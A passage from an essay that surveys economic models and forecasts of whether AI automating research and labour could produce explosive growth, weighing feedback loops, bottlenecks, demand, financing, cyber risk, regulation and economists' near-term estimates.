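In that example, the growth of research effort is simply given. AI could change this, because an AI researcher is a program running on a computer. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the step that recent models take:

S = C × A

Here C is the computing power that goes into research, and A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it gets out of each unit of computing. An algorithm that halves the computing needed per AI researcher doubles the number of researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

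growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ/β exceeds 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, so each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even on the same chips. If λ/β is below 1, progress slows down unless computing power keeps growing.

The ratio differs enormously between fields:

| Field | Doublings of technology per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Whole economy, past century | 0.3 |
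| AI software | about 1 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2011 | 4.8 |

The first figure follows from MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, and the second is Tadepalli's central estimate. The third comes from figures in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold over those 40 years, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold.

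However, a better chip design adds no automated researchers until a factory has made the chips. For this reason, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* separates three loops and estimates the chance that each could sustain acceleration by itself. The chance is about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips. These estimates are judgements, but their order makes sense. Making more chips is the loop most likely to sustain acceleration, but it has to wait for new factories.

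Software progress would continue at a ratio slightly below 1 as long as computing power kept growing. At a ratio of 0.8, efficiency grows four times as fast as computing power in the long run. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

### How much automation would tip the economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. Their model has two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research makes researchers in other fields more productive, as when better chips run more AI programmers. Better technology also raises output, and people spend some of the extra output on more research and computing. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than diminishing returns. In their paper, "explosive" means that growth keeps accelerating,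 not that it exceeds 30 percent.

A simplified version with only one kind of technology shows how the loops combine. Let machines do a share f of the work in both production and research, and let the elasticity of substitution between tasks be one. With capital's original share at one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1.5/(1 − f) percent. That raises research effort by f times as much, and technology then improves by 0.31 times the rise in effort. Each 1 percent improvement therefore leads to a further improvement of

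0.31 × 1.5 × f / (1 − f) percent

Growth accelerates once this exceeds 1 percent, which takes automation of 68 percent of tasks.

The threshold in the full model is far lower. Davidson and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column about the paper, that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would reach it. Their model treats AI software and chips as separate fields, where research has produced much larger gains than in the rest of the economy. Automating a task in chip research therefore contributes several times as much toward reaching the threshold as automating a task in the production of final goods.

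Growth would speed up well before the threshold. Automating 8 percent of tasks would double the long-run growth rate, because each improvement leads to further improvements. If each one is half as large as the one before, the total is twice the original improvement. At the threshold, each improvement leads to another of the same size, so the total has no limit.

Like the simplified version, the 13 percent figure assumes an elasticity of one between tasks, so weak links cannot hold growth back. At the rate Jones and Tonetti measured, machines have taken over 13 percent of the remaining human tasks about every eight years since 1950, yet growth has not accelerated sharply, which gives reason to doubt that assumption. If tasks are complements, each extra AI worker adds less as their number grows, and the acceleration fades. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They find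 that growth can still explode, but only if machines keep taking over new tasks quickly enough, so the speed of automation matters more than any single threshold.

Even an economy that has crossed the threshold might accelerate very slowly. If the growth rate is proportional to A^ε, where ε measures how far the economy is past the threshold, then

years until the equation reaches infinity = 1 / (ε × starting growth rate)

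Starting from 3 percent growth with an ε of 0.1, output takes 333 years to become infinite, and the growth rate takes half that time to double to 6 percent. With an ε of 1, the growth rate doubles in 17 years. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that an economy near the threshold could take "many decades" to explode. Their most dramatic result, infinite output within six years, comes from a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The simulation has no bottlenecks and starts from the present speed of AI progress, which is far above 3 percent a year.

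### How short an improvement cycle can get

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system can't help to build its successor until it is finished itself. Ord shows how much this matters with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They can then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which leads to an infinite number of doublings after four years.

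If no cycle can take less than three months, computers are 32 times as fast after four years and 512 times as fast after five, and their speed keeps multiplying by 16 every year. That is very fast, but still exponential. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the cycles shrink towards zero fast enough, no matter how large each improvement is. He expects growth to accelerate while AI takes over from human researchers, then to be fast and exponential, and finally to slow as AI approaches some ceiling.

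An improvement cycle can take seconds when an AI system rewrites the software tools around it, but a better training method takes months, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography could take decades. Ord thinks the shortest cycles would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed, since they cover only a small part of what makes AI better. The slow cycles affect the wider economy in much the same way as the construction lags in Binder's model.

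### Whether software alone could accelerate

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. Both would have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improved, a growing number of AI researchers would wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do, and if only capability improved, the same computing power would be spread across more tasks.

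To measure capability, Tadepalli used METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. The limit that the remaining human tasks place on research follows the same formula as the gain from free tasks, with σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 0.61. Doubling research effort raises that limit by 3.45 doublings. Even with σ at zero, the formula gives about 1.35 doublings, still above the threshold of 1.

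Efficiency is the weaker part. Tadepalli estimates that it grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, against 0.86 for research effort, a ratio of 1.07. In 200,000 simulations with different inputs, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined, and published estimates of it range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The two conditions never held together in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but they did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

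A ratio of 1.07 would also produce very little acceleration. With λ at 0.75 and efficiency improving at its recent pace, the rate of progress would take about 11 years to double. Any sudden speed-up would have to come mainly from the initial jump in research effort when AI replaced human researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated in 2025 that this jump would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and could compress as many as ten.

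Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million researchers would compete for the same chips. He cites estimates of how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, and they range from not at all to fairly easily.

AI already does much of the work inside the companies that build it. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*. People still set the priorities and judged the results. In September OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would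 take a skilled researcher several days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on one test, AI systems reproduced published research results about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later.

More output from agents does not translate directly into faster progress. If an agent's workday were worth a person's, OpenAI's research effort would have been 4.1 times as large, and with λ at 0.75 its research would have moved 2.9 times as fast. According to the website Globaia, METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026 and concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled. The comparison is loose because the companies differ, but one would expect a smaller gain while people still have to do part of the work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI admits it does not yet know how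 to reach full self-improvement safely, so the company might not go as fast as it could.

### Research that has to wait for the world

Mathematics and software have moved fastest because AI can check a proof or a program on a computer. AI systems have solved long-standing problems in mathematics using little besides computing power. In laboratory science, they have had more of a supporting role. OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) describes researchers using them to interpret complex data and speed up rounds of experiments, but someone still has to run the experiments.

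AI can sometimes replace experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one year. But AlphaFold mostly gives a protein's final shape, while experiments also reveal details that matter for how a drug works. AlphaFold also learned from structures that biologists had spent decades collecting, and many fields have no such collection.

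Where experiments remain necessary, faster thinking saves only part of the time. A drug that takes ten years to develop, seven of them in human trials, would still take seven years if AI did everything else instantly. A plant breeder who needs eight generations of a crop that ripens once a year has to wait eight years, unless a greenhouse allows extra harvests. An engineer who wants to know whether a new bearing lasts five years can shorten the test by running it hotter and faster, but has to assume that this causes the same kind of wear as normal use.

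MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fixed delays postpone faster progress but don't prevent it. With ten times as many seven-year drug trials running at once, ten times as many drugs would reach patients each year after the first seven years. The argument is weaker where each experiment depends on the result of the last. Three successive seven-year trials take 21 years no matter how many laboratories take part. This constraint is another form of Ord's minimum cycle length.

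### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade of matching human researchers. For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort would first have to rise about 21-fold, since λ is 0.75, and then grow by 40 percent a year to keep up as ideas got harder to find. Together, these amount to roughly a 600-fold increase over ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year and reaches ten million times its starting level, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

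To account for experiments, they then assume that research is 70 percent thinking and 30 percent physical work and equipment. If the physical part doesn't grow, thinking must increase about 7,000-fold instead of 600-fold. They round this up to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of what the conservative scenario provides.

This margin assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between thinking and experiments, which means enough thinking can replace any experiment. If the elasticity is 0.3, even unlimited thinking would only raise effective research effort 1.7-fold and speed up progress by half. At 0.5, progress would be about 2.5 times as fast. With elasticities this low, laboratories, pilot plants and trials would have to grow 190- to 370-fold in ten years, or 70 to 80 percent a year, to get the full 600-fold increase in research effort. That is about as fast as Binder's automated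 economy grows when it reinvests everything. In fields that depend on experiments, a century of progress in a decade would therefore probably have to come after the industrial explosion rather than cause it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help researchers learn much more from each experiment. Researchers with almost unlimited time to think could choose the most informative experiments, analyse the results in far more detail and reuse old data. Simulations could replace some physical tests in biochemistry, materials science and robotics, though their accuracy depends on the measurements behind them. All of this seems likely to help, but nobody knows by how much. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a model, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which more and more of the remaining work has to happen in sequence. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress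 only about 13 times as fast, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that the slowest fields don't limit the average. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance enough to bring overall progress to a century's worth even if medicine made none. This is a reasonable way to count discoveries but a poor guide to GDP because of Baumol's cost disease, which they acknowledge in a note.

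A century of progress at 1.25 percent a year would make technology about 3.5 times as productive. In the Solow model, output per worker would rise about 6.4-fold once investment had caught up. If this all happened within a decade, growth would average 20 percent a year, below the threshold for explosive growth, because production would still need workers. Under full automation, the same progress would raise the growth rate itself. In the Y = AK economy that needs 3 units of capital per unit of output and saves 20 percent, growth would rise from 1.7 percent a year to 18 percent. For that to happen, research would have to raise the output of each machine, which most of the progress in US manufacturing since 1947 did not do.

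## Would people adopt, finance, buy and permit it?

Growth also depends on whether firms use AI and robots, investors pay for them, customers buy what they make and governments allow it. Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, and most of their doubts are about these other steps. They argue that forecasts of double-digit growth rely on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

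1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

These five assumptions aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities can make growth look too unlikely. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, multiplying would give only a 17 percent chance that all five hold. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that their own list of objections isn't independent either, because AI good enough to get around one bottleneck can probably get around others too.

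The fifth assumption isn't always necessary either, though the other four are harder to do without. Binder's estimate of one doubling a year involves no new research, and Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of the gains would come from AI doing ordinary work.

### How quickly firms would adopt it

The usual historical comparison is with electricity. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) points out that the wave of invention that began around 1870 had created an entirely different world fifty years later, yet growth was never extreme. Factory owners at first used one large electric motor to drive the same shafts and belts as the old steam engine. The big gains came only after they rebuilt their factories with a separate motor for each machine. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive)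 Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found just one lasting change in the size of yearly US productivity gains over 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread.

Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But using a tool is a much smaller step than reorganising a business around it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms still use AI little or not at all, and its effect on productivity has been small. Moll and Imas suspect that some forecasters extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy.

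Fast adoption can also produce a burst of growth that soon ends. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had it. In Jones and Tonetti's example, automating all cognitive work raises GDP by a fifth. That gain would add 0.9 percent a year to GDP if spread over 20 years, or 4.7 percent a year if spread over four.

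Binder expects AGI to spread more like skilled workers arriving in the economy than like cars or trains, because a firm can give a new employee an existing job without redesigning the business. Moll and Imas reject this comparison, partly because of what they call "messy jobs", which Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* also discusses. Even if AI can do each task that a junior analyst used to do, the analyst's job won't necessarily disappear.

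The electricity comparison fits today's AI better, because firms have to rearrange work around the tasks it can't do. AGI by definition can take on a task as a skilled employee would, so Binder's comparison suits it better. New firms could also start out fully automated, so automation wouldn't have to wait for old firms to reorganise. But new firms would still need customers, permits and equipment, and Conversable Economist adds that slow organisational and political change can itself be a weak link.

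Modest growth over the next 10 to 15 years would be weak evidence against explosive growth later. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if machines take over tasks at a constant pace, most of the growth comes at the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. If machines took over 1 percent of today's tasks each year, then by the weak-link formula given earlier, with an elasticity of 0.3 and workers free to change jobs, growth would be 1.4 percent in the first year, 2.9 percent after 50 years, 16 percent after 90 and 38 percent after 95. The slow early growth supports Moll and Imas about the next 10 to 15 years.

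### Cost disease and the way GDP adds things up

The second assumption is about Baumol's cost disease, the shift of spending towards work that is hard to automate. This shift can slow GDP growth to almost zero even while factories keep doubling their output.

A hypothetical economy produces 100 units of manufactured goods and 100 hours of care a year, and each unit and each hour sells for $1. Only people can provide care, and the number of hours never changes. Machines double the output of goods every year, but people buy twice as many only if the price falls by three-quarters.

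| Year | Goods produced | Price of goods | Share of spending on goods | GDP growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 200 | 25 cents | 33% | 34% |
| 2 | 400 | 6 cents | 20% | 22% |
| 3 | 800 | 1.6 cents | 11% | 13% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 0.1 cents | 3% | 4% |
| 10 | 102,400 | almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After ten years the economy makes about a thousand times as many goods, but its GDP has only doubled. As in the earlier haircut example, each doubling of factory output adds less to GDP as the share of spending on goods shrinks.

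US statisticians calculate each year's growth at both the old and the new prices, then take the geometric mean of the two. In the first year, output rises from $200 to $300, or 50 percent, at the old prices, and from $125 to $150, or 20 percent, at the new ones. The mean is 34 percent. Linking these yearly rates together gives a "chain-type" measure, which will also settle Moll's wager in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). If the statisticians used year 0 prices throughout, they would value the thousandth shirt as highly as the first, and GDP would be more than 500 times as large after ten years.

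Even in this example, GDP grows explosively for one year and by more than 10 percent for two more. If the people who used to make goods moved into care and doubled the hours of care, GDP would end up at about four times its starting size. Cost disease limits how long fast GDP growth can last, and the limit depends on what share of their spending people shift to human work.

These shifts can be large. Imas gives the example of farming, which fell from 40 percent of the workforce to under 2 percent as food became cheap. He argues that falling prices are only part of the explanation (Fortune, 2026). He cites a 2021 paper which found that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors, because richer people want different things. He expects spending to move towards goods and services that people value because a person made or provided them.

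Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this preference could prevent explosive growth. They guess that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. If the share is 10 percent and the elasticity of substitution is one third, automating everything else would raise output 32-fold. Even if people insisted on a human for a quarter of tasks, output would rise eightfold. These shares are guesses, and annual growth depends as much on how long the rise takes as on its size. If output rises eightfold over eight years, it grows 30 percent a year, but over 25 years it grows less than 9 percent a year.

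People might also want many more manufactured goods than the table assumes. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled every year once the economy had been rebuilt, reaching that level would still take less than four years.

Binder's main reply is that cost disease does not stop physical production from expanding. He is right, but Moll and Imas are forecasting GDP, so both forecasts could come true.

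### Who would buy the output

Diane Coyle observes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that nearly all economic studies of AI are about how much more it could help people produce, and few are about what the extra production would be for. Imas illustrates a related problem in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an imaginary island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using equipment that belongs to ten owners. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the work, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

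For a whole economy, Imas uses a standard formula for output in the short run:

GDP = basic spending / (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Basic spending is what people buy regardless of their income. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Workers receive 60 percent of income at first, so people spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar. With basic spending of 38, GDP is 38/0.38, or 100. AI then cuts the workers' share of income to 5 percent, and the average falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise basic spending to 40, but GDP still falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

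This version of the model leaves out investment, such as new factories paid for with owners' savings. When Imas adds it, investment must rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep GDP at 100. He considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects to invest in. Without them, GDP falls to about 37.

An economy that can build robots to do its work would have many more profitable projects. Binder expects heavy investment in robots and automated factories, because an automated factory would cost little more than an ordinary one and need no workers. Demand would therefore collapse only in the odd case where robots could replace nearly all workers but building more of them wasn't worthwhile. Regulation or a shortage of materials could cause this, but the shortage of customers would then be a secondary problem.

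But investment has to lead to something people want. Hammond argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outgrow consumption and profits would collapse, leaving something like China's empty "ghost cities". Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that as automation raises investment's share of output, the consumer market could become too small to make further AI innovation profitable.

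Governments could fill much of this gap by taxing the owners of machines and buying houses, hospitals or weapons. They might want ever more weapons for as long as their rivals kept building them, and Binder expects the same kind of rivalry to keep investment high. Output could therefore plausibly keep growing without ordinary consumers, though ordinary people would not necessarily benefit.

Imas thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy, because automation is likely to be gradual, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably act before output fell. His preferred remedy is a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does. People couldn't sell their shares in the fund. If dividends restored workers' share of income to 60 percent in his example, GDP would be about 105 instead of 52. He expects weak demand to keep growth towards the lower end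 of current forecasts.

### Who would pay for the machines

Too little saving could also shrink the economy. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which software lasts longer and longer, so firms need fewer programmers and wages fall. Young workers then save less, and the economy can't maintain its machines and buildings. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level, while the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to respond.

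For now, AI companies have no trouble raising money. Investors put about $430 billion of venture capital into AI in the first half of 2026, compared with $254 billion in all of 2025, according to figures from the accounting firm EY in International Business Times' *Enterprise AI Investment Puts Greater Focus on Practical AI Value* (2026). A full year of venture funding at that pace would still be less than 1 percent of world output, and very little of it would go toward building automated steelworks.

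This funding depends on confidence. Furman estimates that data-centre construction and the stock market boom have together raised US GDP by about 0.6 percent, roughly twice the effect of construction alone. If AI shares lost their gains, much of that extra output could disappear too.

A market crash could delay automation by some years, particularly if it came before robots were useful. Investors in today's AI companies have to believe in profits that may be far off, but a robot that paid for itself within a year would be easy to finance even in a bad market.

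### Cyberattacks

In the Y = AK model, attacks that destroy machines have the same effect as faster depreciation. Suppose attacks destroyed 5 percent of all capital every year, or about $3.5 trillion in the United States. An economy that would otherwise grow by 5 percent a year would stop growing. Binder's automated economy, which could grow by about 80 percent a year, would still grow by more than 70 percent. Attackers would have to destroy a third of its capital every year to bring growth below 30 percent.

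Cyber incidents are therefore a much greater threat to the early years than to an industrial explosion already under way. Even then, the response to attacks could slow growth more than the damage does. Factories that run on copies of the same AI model would share its weaknesses, so one attack could stop many of them at once. Firms might therefore require people to approve important decisions, and those approvals could become a bottleneck. Governments might also restrict the models. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities.

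### Whether governments would allow it

Moll and Imas don't list regulation as a separate condition, but a government that keeps AI out of a job prevents automation as surely as a technical obstacle does. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss three ways governments could do this: restricting the largest training runs, requiring human supervision in places such as courtrooms and hospitals, or using copyright law to limit training data.

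Limits on training are easiest to enforce while the most capable models need enormous data centres, and they become harder to enforce as software improves. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. After ten years at that rate, a developer could match a restricted model with between 1/180 and 1/10,000 of the original computing. To enforce the limits, governments would have to monitor ever smaller data centres worldwide for decades.

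Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Countries can give up nuclear power without losing much, but several have built nuclear weapons for the military advantage, despite international agreements. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite England's attempts to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers carried machines and blueprints abroad despite export bans, and skilled workers left too. Parliament eventually repealed the laws.

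The English example supports only part of their argument. England wanted to use the machines and keep them from other countries, while a government worried about AI might restrict its use at home. It can do that without other countries' agreement, for example by refusing permits for factories and power lines.

Binder argues that competition would make such restrictions too damaging to keep. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to another state. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, since a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to prevent every other country from using the robots, and the temptation to use them would never go away.

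This argument is strong against a permanent worldwide ban but much weaker against a delay of five or ten years. The advantage becomes obvious only after some country has started to pull ahead, and Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years. Until then, voters would mostly see building sites and lost jobs. Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment, and a delay of this length could make Moll and Imas right about the next 10 to 15 years.

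Hammond doubts that today's institutions could cope with explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu are encouraged by the example of China, which grew by about 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent in its best years. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base. He compares this to passengers in a car, who can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but could be killed by going from 60 to 600 in the same time. He thinks anyone who expects growth to overcome regulation is also predicting massive violations of property rights and a change of political system.

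The car analogy doesn't show where the limit is, but getting enough construction approved would be a problem. If a country's buildings, roads and power lines grew by 30 percent a year, officials would have to approve as much new construction in 2.6 years as already exists. Developers could avoid some disputes by building in deserts or special industrial zones, but they would still need mines, ports and transmission lines elsewhere. If Binder is right that some country would always say yes, the fastest growth would probably start where the government could change its planning and property laws quickly, or ignore them.

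## What do near-term forecasts and current data show?

In most economists' forecasts, AI adds between 0.1 and about 1 percentage point to annual growth over the next decade. Much higher forecasts assume that AI will soon do a large share of office work. Current US data fit the low forecasts, but the data would look much the same at this stage if faster growth were coming.

### One formula, two answers

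Daron Acemoglu published a formula in 2024 for the productivity gain from AI. Later that year Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own numbers into it and got an answer ten times as large. The formula is

TFP gain = exposed tasks × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

Exposed tasks are tasks AI could do or speed up, measured as a share of GDP. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks where AI saves more than it costs. The last two terms are the fall in labour costs on those tasks and labour's share of total costs. For example, if a tenth of all spending goes on bookkeeping and bookkeeping becomes 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 2 percent more with the same resources.

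MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the inputs side by side:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 |

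Each input differs by at most a factor of three, but the differences multiply. Acemoglu took his exposure figure from a study that rated which tasks language models could speed up. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study that rated the abilities each job requires, and they assumed that the 60 percent of tasks it classed as exposed also made up about 60 percent of GDP.

Both papers take the profitable share from a study of computer vision, which found that US firms would gain from automating only 23 percent of the relevant tasks at current costs. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach 80 percent.

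Of Acemoglu's inputs, the 23 percent is the most outdated. Even a 22 percent yearly fall in costs now looks slow, since better algorithms alone make AI models three times as efficient each year, according to an estimate cited by Carollo and colleagues. The estimates of cost savings come from studies published in 2023, before AI could carry out long tasks by itself. Actual use has also grown quickly. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks after ten years (20 percent times 23 percent). By mid-2026, AI was already doing or assisting with about 1.4 percent of tasks, according to the estimates that Korinek and colleagues use.

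In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a gain of roughly 0.55 percent over the decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He told Lichtenberg that very large gains would need something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. Binder could agree that such gains need AGI, because his own estimate applies only after full automation.

The formula would be the wrong tool for that case anyway. If AI did every task in the economy and cut labour costs to zero, the formula would give a TFP gain of 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year for ten years. It works well for small changes to an economy that still needs workers, but it leaves out the process behind explosive growth, in which machines build more machines. We therefore can't use a low estimate from it to judge whether such growth is possible.

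Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from past technology booms. Annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points if AI matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it matched the US computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. They expect either boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas.

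### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, who built their model at the Anthropic Institute, start from nearly the same quantities as Acemoglu: how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, and how much each use saves. They also model what happens to workers and capital. AI either helps a worker with a task or does it alone, in which case the worker has to find something else to do. In the model, AI can affect only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks that people still do limit output.

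The values for 2030 are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with or by AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
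| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that this scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Some economists who reviewed the model thought it was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects that are already visible.

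In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13 percent, close to what Acemoglu's formula gives with the same inputs. Most of the rest of the 32 percent comes from investment. Moving work from people to machines requires more machines, and the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI.

The extreme scenario's 56 percent increase in capital comes to roughly $66 trillion over three and a half years, since the model has about 3.5 units of capital per unit of yearly output. That is about $19 trillion a year, while US GDP is only a little over $30 trillion. Even the substantial scenario needs about $4.6 trillion of extra investment a year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than past saving would allow, but argue that much of it would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and firms can install within a year or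 two. When they make capital harder to expand, the extreme scenario's gain in GDP falls from 32 to 21 percent. The 15 percent growth rate therefore depends on an unprecedented investment boom as well as on very capable AI.

It also could not last without robots, which the model leaves out. If AI did all cognitive work at no cost and investment kept up, output per worker would be about seven times as high, by the weak-link formula given earlier. That equals 14 years of growth at 15 percent, after which physical work would limit growth.

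On the other hand, the model probably understates the effect on research. In the extreme scenario, ideas are only 0.6 percent further ahead by 2030, because the larger economy simply spends more on research and new ideas take decades to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. More than one reviewer made the same criticism.

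### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. The median economist expected US GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. That is slightly above most official forecasts and close to the 2.4 percent average of the previous five years.

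Economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of very rapid progress. In it, by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and outperforms every software engineer, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. A capability counts only if AI provides it as cheaply and reliably as a person would. This scenario is close to full automation, at least in what machines are able to do.

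| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | Expected, 2045–2049 | If progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | If progress is rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The 2025–2029 forecasts are five-year averages, so they could include a late acceleration. If growth were 2 percent a year for four years and 8.7 percent in the fifth, the average would be 3.3 percent. But the forecasts for the late 2040s cover a period 15 years after machines have gained these abilities, and the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5 percent a year, which would double GDP in 20 years. In Binder's model of the changeover, energy output doubles in about four years.

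So different views about AI progress can't explain most of this gap. Within their sample, Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. The economists mentioned slow adoption, ageing populations, political conflict and shortages of energy and chips. Several pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

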